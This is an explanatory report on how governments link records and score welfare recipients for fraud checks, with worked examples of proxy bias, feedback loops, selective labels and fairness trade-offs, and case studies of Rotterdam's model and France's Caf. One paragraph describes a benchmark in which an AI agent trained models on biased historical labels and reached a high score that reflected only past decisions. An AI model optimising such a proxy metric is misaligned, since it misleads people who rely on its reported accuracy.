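# Discrimination in Large-Scale Data Mining for Welfare Fraud, and Its Treatment in Privacy Law

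## How governments use linked data to look for welfare fraud

Welfare agencies pay benefits largely based on what recipients tell them about who lives in the home, what each person earns and how high the rent is. Some of that information is wrong or out of date, and governments have used computers to look for the errors for more than twenty years. Through data linkage, they join the records that separate offices hold about the same person, such as tax, benefits, housing and vehicle records. They may then use data mining, which searches large datasets for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, to estimate how likely each recipient is to be receiving money they are not entitled to. Officials question, visit or write to the people with the highest estimates.

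Britain, France, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States have all used such systems. A recurring complaint is that the extra scrutiny falls more heavily on migrants, women, disabled people and the poor. Courts, data protection authorities and parliamentary inquiries have taken up that complaint under several different bodies of law.

### One recipient, five steps

The French system is a convenient example because the government has published its variables and most of their weights in Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Caf, the network of family benefits offices, pays 13.8 million households every month. For example, a woman might work part-time, rent a flat and live with her twenty-year-old daughter. Caf would add about €200 a month to her wages through a top-up for low earners and pay part of her rent.

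The first step is to link records. Caf already holds what the woman has declared about her family, income and home. It also exchanges data with the employment agency and the tax administration, and since March 2025 her quarterly income declaration has come pre-filled with her employer's payroll figures. But the French scoring model uses almost no data from outside Caf's own files. Other governments have gathered more. For SyRI, the Dutch system that a court ruled unlawful in 2020, an intermediary combined data from several public bodies, using codes instead of names, and restored the names only in suspicious cases, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021). In Britain, auditors visiting a benefits office for the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) saw that staff could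 enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match two records of the same claimant.

Next, a computer applies a set of risk indicators or a statistical model to the woman's file. A risk indicator is a single fact that a system treats as a sign of fraud or error. The French model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact a weight and combines the weights to estimate the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Caf's statisticians fitted it to 12,000 households that inspectors had checked at random, 18% of which had been overpaid by that much for that long.

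Caf publishes most of the weights as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is not. In the version of the model for payments since March 2025, a child over 19 in the home multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 2.1, a wage top-up of between €150 and €250 a month by 2, and total benefits of between €200 and €1,400 a month by 1.8. Multiplied together, the three factors make the woman's odds about 7.6 times those of an otherwise identical household with none of them. Caf has an explanation for each factor, though none of the factors is evidence that this particular woman has done anything wrong. A grown child, for instance, is more likely to have a job that the family forgets to declare, and larger payments leave more room for large mistakes.

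The result is her risk score, a number used to rank her against other recipients. Caf recalculates these scores every month for every household, including those not suspected of anything.

Agencies differ in how they use the scores to select cases. Caf's inspectors work from a list of files ranked from highest to lowest score, but they also use other information and plan home visits to reduce travel. They may skip a high-scoring file, and since March 2026 they must normally leave 24 months between score-based checks of the same recipient. The British Department for Work and Pensions instead uses a cut-off for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Its model scores each request, and the department holds payment on every request above a certain score while a caseworker reviews it.

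The last step is a check, which may be a request for documents, an interview or a home visit, followed by an official's decision. In 2024 the French model led to 166,000 checks, a third of them in person. If the woman's daughter had a summer job that nobody declared, Caf will ask for money back. Checks can also find underpayments. Across all of Caf's checks that year, a quarter of the money corrected was owed to recipients. In the British system, the caseworker does not know whether the model or a random draw produced the referral, as a precaution against simply trusting the score.

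### Matches, profiles and trained models

The simplest systems that search linked data compare two records and flag any disagreement, without making a prediction. For example, a man may have declared no earnings while a payroll return shows a wage. Such a match concerns a specific fact about one person, but it does not show which record is right. Matches account for most checks. Of the 31.5 million checks that Caf carried out in 2024, 92% were automatic corrections after an exchange of data with another body, and fewer than 1% came from the risk score.

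A rule-based profile describes the circumstances in which the people who wrote it expect fraud or error. For SyRI, the Dutch government gave the examples of a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, or the ownership of several garages and a succession of vehicles, as a sign of concealed assets. Many honest people fit such a description. Britain's largest programme of benefit checks, the Targeted Case Review, also selects claims mostly by rules, which the Department for Work and Pensions derives from data on activity, behaviour and circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error. Its agents reviewed 1.15 million Universal Credit claims between August 2022 and March 2025.

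In a trained model, an algorithm rather than a person estimates from past cases which facts were associated with fraud or error, and how strongly. The results therefore depend heavily on the cases used for training. Caf used a random sample and then froze the model for several years, so the results of later checks cannot alter it. The British department trained its model on historical claims and feeds the outcomes of caseworkers' reviews back into the algorithm.

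In practice these methods overlap. An analyst may turn a pattern found by data mining into a rule, and a trained model may use the result of a match as a variable. The difference still matters to the person who is flagged, who can contest a match by showing that a record is wrong but will find it much harder to contest a score when every fact behind it is correct.

### The government's case

The first argument for using linked data is financial. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that Britain overpaid £9.9 billion in benefits, or 3.2% of the total, in the financial year to March 2026. After recoveries, the loss was £8.6 billion. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), it was the 38th year in which auditors had qualified the department's accounts because of fraud and error.

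Staffing is the other constraint. Caf has about 700 sworn inspectors, who made 91,000 home visits in 2024. At that pace, they would need about 150 years to visit every recipient household once. The argument for scoring is that officials who can check only a few people should check those most likely to have been overpaid, and that a good score also spares many others a pointless inspection.

The evidence that risk scores work better than random checks is mixed. The British department found that its model for advances was around three times better at identifying fraud risk than a random control group, but the estimated savings were only £4.4 million over three years, and the department has no figure for the model's cost. The Targeted Case Review saved far more, an estimated £581 million by March 2025. However, 20% of the claims it reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, compared with 24% in the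 random sample that the department draws for its annual statistics. The department says the two exercises are hard to compare because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, while the review programme looks for larger ones. That is a fair point, but it is still unclear how much better than chance the targeting is. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), looked at government profiling as a whole and concluded that proof of added value is often missing. The commission wants agencies to stop profiling and to check either everyone or a random selection.

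Governments add that a score only directs attention to a case and a human makes the decision. This accurately describes the French and British procedures. But claimants flagged by the British model have to find and submit extra evidence, and they are typically paid a day later than claimants approved automatically. A working group within the ethics committee of Cnaf, the national fund that heads the Caf network, also discussed a real risk that the law would treat the process as an automated decision, even with a person involved, if the score effectively determines the outcome.

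### What counts as fraud

Official definitions of fraud are often broader than the ordinary meaning, deceit. The British statistics divide overpayments into fraud (£6.8 billion of the £9.9 billion), claimant error (£2.0 billion) and official error (£1.1 billion), and a case may count as fraud on a suspicion of fraudulent intent, without proof. The line between claimant error and official error is also open to dispute. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, the department sometimes records the overpayment as claimant error, even though it pays that other benefit itself. The National Audit Office has objected to this practice since 2018-19.

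The Netherlands went further with its Fraud Act, in force since January 2013, which treated anyone who culpably failed to report information as having committed fraud. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, had recommended reserving the word "fraud" for deceit where intent can be presumed, but the cabinet declined. Recipients had to repay the overpaid benefits and, in principle, pay a fine of the same amount.

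For the Nationale ombudsman's *Geen fraudeur, toch boete* ("Not a fraudster, fined anyway", 2014), investigators read about 500 decisions under the Act and found many people who had not intended to cheat. Some had not understood what they had to report. Others had reported it, but the information never reached the right desk. Some did not have the information themselves by the deadline, and others forgot, were ill, or were in the middle of a personal tragedy. The state pension agency had told one couple in writing that they need not declare the wife's income because the agency already knew it. Half a year later it demanded repayment and a fine of the same amount, over €6,600 in total. A woman on a zero-hours contract asked the unemployment agency for a meeting to make sure she was following the rules, and mentioned there that she had worked some hours. The agency fined her €150 because she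 was three days past the deadline for reporting them.

In November 2014 the highest Dutch court for social security cases curbed the fines, and agencies have imposed lower ones since. The wide meaning of fraud still matters for data mining, because a model trained on cases from such a regime will pick out people who struggle with forms along with people who cheat. Caf uses the word "fraud" more carefully and describes almost all of its checks as a search for mistaken declarations. Only 7% of the checks that began with its risk score ended in a finding of fraud.

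### Discrimination, private life and data protection

The law offers three main ways to challenge such a system in Europe, and each begins with a different question.

Equality law limits when the state may treat one person or group worse than another on grounds such as race, sex or disability, known as protected characteristics. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, as if a benefits office ordered a home visit because an applicant was Roma. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, the Dutch student finance agency selected students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents, and students with a migration background were more likely to be checked. The agency apologised for indirect discrimination in 2024.

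A proxy is a neutral fact that stands in for a protected characteristic, and the standard example is a postcode. A protected characteristic can also be a proxy for another one. In the childcare benefits affair, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents, officials used recipients' second nationality when selecting whom to check. This is a direct distinction by nationality, and it can also be an indirect distinction by ethnic origin, because most dual nationals in the Netherlands have a migration background.

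A government may defend an indirect effect by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. This is called objective justification. Caf's choice of variables gives an idea of how this works. Its statisticians left out the recipient's sex and address because no benefit rule depends on them. They also left out nationality, which some rules depend on, because they considered it too sensitive. They kept income, although French law also protects people in economic hardship, reasoning that most of the benefits at risk of overpayment depend on income.

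A system that treated everybody equally badly could still breach the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the right concerns what the state does to each person. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken set out the test in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (2021), under which an interference must be in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. The law must both permit the system and contain safeguards against arbitrary use. Fighting welfare fraud easily qualifies as a legitimate aim, so the argument is usually about whether the intrusion is proportionate and the safeguards adequate.

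Data protection law sets rules for anyone who handles personal data. In the European Union, the main such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An agency needs a legal basis for using the data, must collect them for a stated purpose, may use no more than that purpose requires, and must be open about what it does. Replacing names with codes does not exempt the data, because someone can still trace them back to a person. The GDPR also restricts decisions made by a computer alone, so it matters a great deal whether an official really decides. It forbids the use of special-category data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, unless an exception applies.

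Checking whether a profile burdens one ethnic group more than another requires knowing the ethnic origin of the people it selects, but the agency running the profile is often not allowed to record it. This can make equality law harder to enforce.

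## Why linkage and scoring can burden some groups more: the theory

A fraud-detection system can lead an agency to check one group more often than others, even when nobody intends it and the groups break the rules equally often. The imbalance can come from the records the agency links, the way it joins them, the facts it uses as risk indicators, or the past cases it uses to train a model. Much of the theory comes from research on policing and criminal courts, where officials also know mostly about the offences they went looking for.

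### Records and the errors in joining them

An agency can find a discrepancy only in records that exist. A household that lives on one salary and owns its home may appear in little more than a tax file and a payroll file, while one that receives a housing allowance, a disability benefit and help with childcare appears in the files of every office involved, and those files may disagree about dates, addresses and incomes. A data-linkage system therefore has more records to compare for people who rely on the state, however honest they are. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme cites a warning from the Dutch police's scientific advisers that some groups, often people in vulnerable positions, leave more digital traces and may get disproportionate attention as a result.

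More records also mean more joins, and any join can go wrong. A program may attach a stranger's wages to a claimant's file because the two share a name and a birth date. It may also fail to connect two records of one person because an office spelled the surname differently. Suppose each join has an independent 1% chance of producing a false discrepancy. Someone whose file needs two joins has about a 2% chance of at least one, and someone whose file needs ten has almost a 10% chance. People who move often, or whose names offices transliterate in several ways, may also face a higher error rate per join, which would widen the gap.

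Errors also arise when two records cover different periods. A worker might earn $5,200 in 4 weeks of a 13-week quarter and truthfully claim unemployment benefit for the other 9. Her employer correctly reports one total for the quarter. If the agency's software spreads that total evenly, it assigns her $400 in every week, including the 9 for which she declared no earnings. Her file then appears to contain nine false declarations and $3,600 of undeclared wages. Spreading the same total evenly would be accurate for a colleague who earns a steady $400 a week.

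The method therefore goes wrong only for people with irregular earnings. Where seasonal and temporary jobs go mostly to one ethnic group, that group will receive most of the false accusations. Michigan's MiDAS, an automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, spread income in this way.

### Proxies

A model that leaves out nationality can still produce different average scores for different nationalities. The model gives weight to facts that often accompany recorded breaches. If one of those facts is more common in group B than in group A, the weight raises B's average score more than A's.

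Proxies are harder to judge when they have some predictive value. During the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch tax authority considered the recipients of the largest benefits the most likely to commit fraud, on the principle of "high benefit, high risk". The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme points out that this mainly hit the parents with the lowest incomes, because they were entitled to the largest benefits. The French model raises the same problem by giving weight to total benefits. The indicator has some basis, but a poor family can't lower a score that rises with its entitlement.

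The same fact can also mean different things in different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of past drug arrests, which are more common among black defendants than their conduct would explain. A model that counts those arrests will overrate a black defendant's risk. This bias is fairly easy to correct if the outcome the model predicts is accurately recorded, because a model with data on race can learn to give the arrests less weight for black defendants. In a benefits office, earlier warnings on a claimant's file could play the same role as past arrests. The correction would then need data on ethnic origin, which the office may often lack.

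### Learning from biased checks

The correction also depends on accurate outcomes, which fraud records rarely provide. Suppose 100,000 people receive a benefit, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B, and 5% of each group break the rules. Inspectors have checked a random 10% of A and a random 30% of B, and they found every breach in the files they checked.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80,000 | 20,000 |
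| True breaches (5%) | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| People checked | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Breaches found | 400 | 300 |
| Breaches found, as a share of the whole group | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Breaches found, as a share of people checked | 5% | 5% |

The files contain 700 of the 5,000 breaches. A model that counts unchecked people as honest estimates a breach rate of 0.5% for A and 1.5% for B. If the model ranks people by group alone, the agency will direct all of its next 5,000 checks at B. Those checks will find about 250 breaches, the same number that 5,000 checks on A would have found, so the agency gains nothing by concentrating on B.

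Few agencies would rank people by group, but ranking by a proxy can have much the same effect. Suppose the model uses only postcodes, and one district has 15,000 people from B and 5,000 from A. If inspectors spread their past checks of each group evenly across districts, the files show 250 breaches in this district, a rate of 1.25%, compared with 0.56% elsewhere. All of the next 5,000 checks then go to this district, and about three quarters of them are on people from B.

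*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated delivery business, contains a similar problem. In the first half of the simulated year, the company's risk engine warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were stealing orders. It never deactivated the other 456, of whom 254 were also stealing. An AI agent trained models on this history and reached a score of 0.932 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score measured agreement with the company's past decisions, which had missed more than half of the thieves among the warned couriers. The agent noted that the records were only proxies for theft, and one version of its instructions had recommended using them.

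Training only on people whom inspectors checked removes the error in the example. It gives 400 breaches in 8,000 checks for A and 300 in 6,000 for B, or 5% for both groups. This works because inspectors chose at random within each group, so the people they checked resemble the rest of the group. Researchers who study learning from incomplete records often assume that the known cases are a random draw from all cases. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call this assumption very strong and propose a weaker one, that the draw is random among people who share certain attributes. The example meets the weaker assumption, with group membership as the attribute.

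The error can return when officials choose whom to check. Suppose officials use tip-offs and experience to pick their 6,000 checks in B, and find 600 of the group's 1,000 breaches instead of the 300 expected from random checks. In A they still choose at random. A model trained only on checked people now estimates a breach rate of 10% for B and 5% for A, entirely because officials picked cases well in B. The next checks then go to B, where only 400 breaches remain among 14,000 unchecked people, a rate of 2.9%, compared with 5% among unchecked people in A.

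This pattern is common in incomplete data. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that known cases are often the ones that were easier to obtain or more obvious. They found that allowing for such a bias improved their models even when they did not know how the selection had worked. That is encouraging, but an agency would still have to guess why its officials opened some files and not others.

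### Feedback

The original error can grow when an agency retrains its model on the results of checks the model prompted. In the example, 5,000 checks on group B add 250 breaches to that group's files. B's recorded breach rate rises from 1.5% to 2.75%, while A's stays at 0.5% because the agency checked nobody in A.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how far this effect can go. In their model, one police officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in the first area and a black ball for each in the second. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. The model assumes, generously to the police, that the officer finds crime at the true rate in whichever area he visits.

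If the two areas have equal crime rates, the officer never learns this. The long-run share of visits to each area is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with the numbers from the benefits example, 400 balls for A and 300 for B, the share of checks that fall on B will settle close to 43%, even though B has only 20% of the people and 20% of the breaches.

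The result is more extreme when the areas' crime rates differ. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, they eventually visit only the second, although it has about 52% of the crime. The officer is slightly more likely to find a crime there, and each crime found makes another visit there more likely.

The paper then applies the model to drug-crime data from Oakland, California, comparing the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with nearly all of them. Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect, because those reports don't depend on where the police go. Even when these reports count as much as officers' own discoveries, the paper's formula still gives the first district about 60% of patrols on the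 Oakland figures. In welfare, the closest equivalent to residents' reports would be a data match that covers every claimant.

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct for this, by discounting discoveries according to how often the police visit. If the officer spends 90% of his days in one area, the system should discard 90% of the incidents he finds there and only 10% of those he finds in the other. Survey statisticians do something equivalent when they divide each observation by its chance of being in the sample. In the benefits example, dividing A's 400 breaches by 10% gives 4,000 and dividing B's 300 by 30% gives 1,000, which are the true numbers. The method works only if the agency knows each person's chance of being checked and that chance is above zero. If the agency checks only people in B, it can't calculate the rate in A from the results.

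A welfare agency could still correct the feedback loop if it chose some checks at random. The French model avoids the loop because it is not updated after training. The British model for benefit advances is more exposed, though the department could use its random control group to correct it.

The urn is much simpler than either of these, with two areas and no information except counts. According to the paper on the urn model, its proposed correction may fail if reports of crime are themselves skewed. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports that predictive policing algorithms produce biased feedback even when the historical data are completely random.

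### Several agencies, the same people

Suppose three agencies each check 10% of the population every year. If they choose independently, 27% of people get at least one check and one person in a thousand gets all three. If they all rely on the same indicators, such as a low income and a recent change of address, they may choose the same people. Then 10% of the population gets three checks a year and everyone else gets none. Each agency would report a selection rate of 10% in both cases.

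A fine from one agency may also become a risk indicator in another agency's model, and the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme describes profiling as reinforcing itself across areas such as law enforcement and social security. Dutch guidelines ask each agency to assess its own profile, so every agency could judge its checks proportionate while none considers their combined effect. The commission wants a central regulator to do that. It also cites research by the Netherlands Institute for Social Research that links repeated discrimination to economic vulnerability and low trust in institutions.

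### What the model is asked to find

Random checks would remove several of these problems, but an agency would still have to decide what its model should predict. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits a random sample of taxpayers line by line. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses about 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. The share of people who understated their tax by at least $200 rose with income. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other income group except people earning nearly $1 million.

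The researchers tested whether better models would fix this. With a simple model of the kind the IRS has historically used, 12.8% of recommended audits would have found no substantial error. A more flexible model cut that figure to 3.5%, but it directed almost all audits to people with lower-middle and middle incomes and none to the richest fifth. It would also have recovered only about $3 billion a year, compared with $6 billion for the simple model. The flexible model ranked people by their chance of misreporting more than $200, and its most confident predictions were for people with modest incomes.

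When the researchers trained a model to predict the amount of unpaid tax instead, audits shifted strongly towards high earners and the sum recovered rose to about $10 billion, but 23% of the audits found nothing. Because the IRS audits many low earners cheaply by mail, a system that maximised the return on each dollar of auditing concentrated almost entirely on them.

The random audits probably understate evasion by the very rich, so the actual mismatch may be larger. In welfare too, a system can have a low share of fruitless checks and still distribute checks unfairly. An agency makes a policy choice when it decides whether to look for any error, for large errors or for errors that are cheap to prove, and that choice can move the burden between rich and poor even when the data are sound.

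### Why fairness measures conflict

One can test whether a system treats two groups equally by comparing their selection rates, hit rates or error rates. The selection rate is the share of each group that gets checked, and the hit rate is the share of those checks that find a breach. The error rates are the share of honest people the system flags and the share of breaches it misses. In most circumstances no system can equalise all of these rates, though each seems reasonable to equalise.

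Suppose a system catches 80% of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 10% of honest people in every group. In a group of 10,000 people with a base rate of 2%, it flags 160 of the 200 rule-breakers and 980 of the 9,800 honest people, so 14% of those flagged have broken a rule. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 4%, it flags 320 of the 400 rule-breakers and 960 of the 9,600 honest people, so 25% of those flagged have broken a rule. The hit rates differ even though the error rates are the same, and in both groups most of the people flagged are honest.

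Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relationship in one equation. Let *p* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate, *c* the share of breaches caught and *f* the share of honest people wrongly flagged. Then

*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) / *h* × *c*

If two groups have the same *h* and *c* but a different *p*, their *f* must differ. To raise the hit rate in the 2% group to 25% while still catching 80% of breaches, the system could flag only 4.9% of that group's honest members. An honest person in the 4% group would then be about twice as likely to face a check as an honest person in the 2% group.

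Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set out three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability of having the predicted property in both groups, people who lack the property should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who have it. A scoring method can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even satisfying them approximately requires something close to one of those cases. The proof applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms.

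Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were accurate. In the data that Chouldechova used, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so the two kinds of equality could not both hold.

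She preferred, at least in some cases, to let the hit rates differ. Keeping them equal while lowering the rate of wrongful ratings for black defendants to that for white defendants would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who did reoffend. Benefits agencies face the same choice. An agency short of inspectors will want a high and equal hit rate, because a lower rate in some group means wasted visits. An honest claimant has more reason to care about the chance of being flagged by mistake.

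### When the base rates are wrong

All of this assumes that the base rates are known. Chouldechova acknowledged this weakness, since her data recorded rearrests and many offenders are never caught. According to the FBI figures she cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, comparisons based on recorded rates may be misleading.

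Drug offences are the clearest case. In surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, but black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite this gap in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* and find that even small biases in the records can overturn a conclusion about fairness.

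They also tested one response to the impossibility proofs, that unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal base rates. They assumed that white defendants had really reoffended as often as the records showed for black defendants, which means that the police had missed offenders amounting to 12% of the white group. The gaps in error rates remained, and they grew under most assumptions about the missed offenders' scores. If those offenders mostly had low scores, for example, the tool had overlooked even more white reoffenders than the records suggested.

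The same caution applies to the benefits example. The true breach rates of A and B are equal, and B's recorded rate is three times A's only because of the agency's past choices about whom to check. The agency might still cite the recorded rates to defend its extra checks on B.

Fogliato and colleagues simplified their main analysis by assuming that the police make no wrongful arrests. That would be a poor assumption for welfare records. Income-spreading produces records of breaches that never happened, and under the Dutch Fraud Act officials recorded people as fraudsters for missing a deadline. Such records contain false breaches and also omit real ones, which makes it harder to say in which direction they are biased. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls errors in the recorded outcome perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning and says that the general problem has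 no perfect solution. It adds that some outcomes are much more reliable than others. For instance, a lender predicting missed payments has records of the missed payments themselves.

### From the models to a real agency

A theoretical model can show that a mechanism is possible and how large its effect would be under stated assumptions. Finding out whether a given agency suffers from it requires that agency's records, which may fit more than one explanation. If the files list a breach for 0.5% of A and 1.5% of B, the agency may have checked two equally honest groups unequally, as in the example. Or it may have checked everybody, and B may really break the rules three times as often. The recorded breaches alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

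Mathematics can sometimes narrow the possible explanations for a skewed dataset. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives the conditions under which such a dataset could have come from two groups with equal true rates and biased labels. Of two example datasets, one could have arisen that way and the other probably could not. Where several explanations remain, someone has to add an assumption or collect new data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains why, using the example of bail. Nobody can observe whether a defendant in custody would have fled, so any estimate relies on assumptions. Files that no inspector opened present the same difficulty, but an inspector can still open them.

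Accuracy figures from a working system deserve similar suspicion, because measures computed only from observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most (*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, 2026). Selection rates are easier to establish because they do not depend on the outcome (*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, 2026). An outsider who knows which people the agency picked, and which groups they belong to, can calculate them directly. However, unequal selection rates do not show why the system selected one group more often.

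The mechanisms can also work against each other. An agency that holds many records on someone has more chances to find a false discrepancy, but those records may also let an official clear up a doubt without a home visit. The balance will vary by benefit. The theory also does not establish that officials would choose more fairly without a score. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tended to be more accurate than professional judgement, and studies that look for racial bias in human decisions.

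## What rebuilt models show: Rotterdam and France

Outsiders can test who gets higher risk scores if they have the file that calculates them, but agencies rarely release it. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained a complete model in 2022 after a year-long dispute. In January 2026, the French family benefits agency published its formula while fighting a court case over an earlier version.

### Obtaining the Rotterdam model

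Rotterdam has about 30,000 residents on welfare. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model it had developed with the consulting firm Accenture, and it typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, in which inspectors counted toothbrushes, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the technical account of its investigation.

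Reporters at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than a hundred public records requests to agencies across Europe, and Rotterdam was the most forthcoming. The city released its source code, list of variables and performance reports, but withheld the trained model, which was needed to calculate scores. It argued that fraudsters would use the file to game the system. The reporters replied that the most influential variable was age, which nobody can change. The city agreed to release the model days after an appeal hearing in September 2022, which the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes.

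Lighthouse obtained the training data by accident. Rotterdam had refused to share them on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead, but the web page containing the charts also contained the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city later asked Lighthouse to delete the records. Lighthouse kept them for the analysis, on the advice of privacy experts and media lawyers, and planned to delete them after publication. It published its findings with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

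### What went into the score

The model is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people by up to nine questions, and each answer determines the next question. Each path through a tree ends in a small number. For example, one path ends in 0.0066 for people who, among other things, had their first child before the age of seventeen and a half and have lived at their address for less than about twelve years. The algorithm builds the trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by the trees before it. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, and their combined results gave a score between 0 and 1.

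In such a model, the same fact can raise one person's score and leave another's unchanged, because a question low in a tree applies only to people with certain answers to the questions above it. No single weight therefore shows the effect of, for example, being a woman.

The trees used 315 variables, including age, sex, district, children, the length of the person's last relationship, days with financial problems, addiction and mental health. About 20 concerned language, and dozens counted appointments, emails and other contact with the city. Others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance and ability to influence others. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) gives the example of low self-esteem, which a caseworker might note as a sign that someone needs help but the model could count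 as a reason for suspicion. Caseworkers wrote less in fields such as "attitude" about people who spoke little Dutch, and for one profile that Lighthouse tested, a missing comment raised the score slightly.

In a chapter of *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that the city could have seen the problem before launch by examining these categories. They used a list of variables that a city alderman had published in 2021, and they connect the variables on motherhood, household and partners to older Dutch ideas about who deserves welfare. The list gave good reason to worry, but it did not show whether each variable raised or lowered a person's risk score. When Lighthouse ran the model, being single made little difference, and speakers of Turkish were under-represented among the high scorers, which few would have expected from the list.

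### The training cases

Rotterdam trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deceit. Rotterdam had selected some of these people at random, some after anonymous tips, and others through themed investigations, which might cover, for instance, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city retrained the model every year, adding the results of checks the model had prompted, which can produce a feedback loop.

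About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. People under 27 made up 6.9% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Age was nonetheless the most important variable, with nearly three times the influence of the next one. Younger people received higher risk scores, though at the youngest end this pattern was based on very few cases.

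### Changing one trait at a time

To measure the effect of sex, Lighthouse made two copies of the training data, one in which everybody was a man and one in which everybody was a woman. It changed nothing else and scored every person in both copies, so any difference between a person's two scores could come only from the variable for sex. Lighthouse then counted how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the top 10% of the training data.

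The reporters did the same for the other variables, but changed linked variables together, since a person can't have no children and two teenagers. They identified more than 130 such dependencies. They also compared the groups as they stood in the data, with all their other differences, and got quite different results.

| Trait | Comparing the groups as they are | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
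| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be above the cut-off | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Is a parent | Over-represented above the cut-off by a factor of 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Is a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely to be above the cut-off |
| Is young | Higher scores at younger ages | Age alone moves the average score from 0.45 to 0.559 |

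Most of the gap between parents and people without children came from facts that tend to accompany having children, such as having been in a relationship, so deleting the variables for children would have removed less than half of it. The model gave a woman a higher risk score than a man with an otherwise identical file, but other differences between women and men in the data partly offset this.

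Welfare recipients in the Netherlands must reach a set level of Dutch or risk a cut in their benefits, so the city held a lot of information on their language skills. When Lighthouse changed all the variables on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score above the cut-off as people with good Dutch. Language is an imperfect proxy for ethnic origin. Many recipients had the language code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and they were also over-represented among the high scorers.

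The reporters also combined traits, because the model treated combinations differently from single traits. They gave everybody in one copy of the data the traits of a migrant mother and everybody in another those of a single Dutch man. The migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to score above the cut-off. These profiles are two extremes, since Lighthouse built them partly from traits it already knew raised the score. Some of the invented people would be very unusual in real life, such as a man over 60 with a small child, and the model's training data may have included nobody like them.

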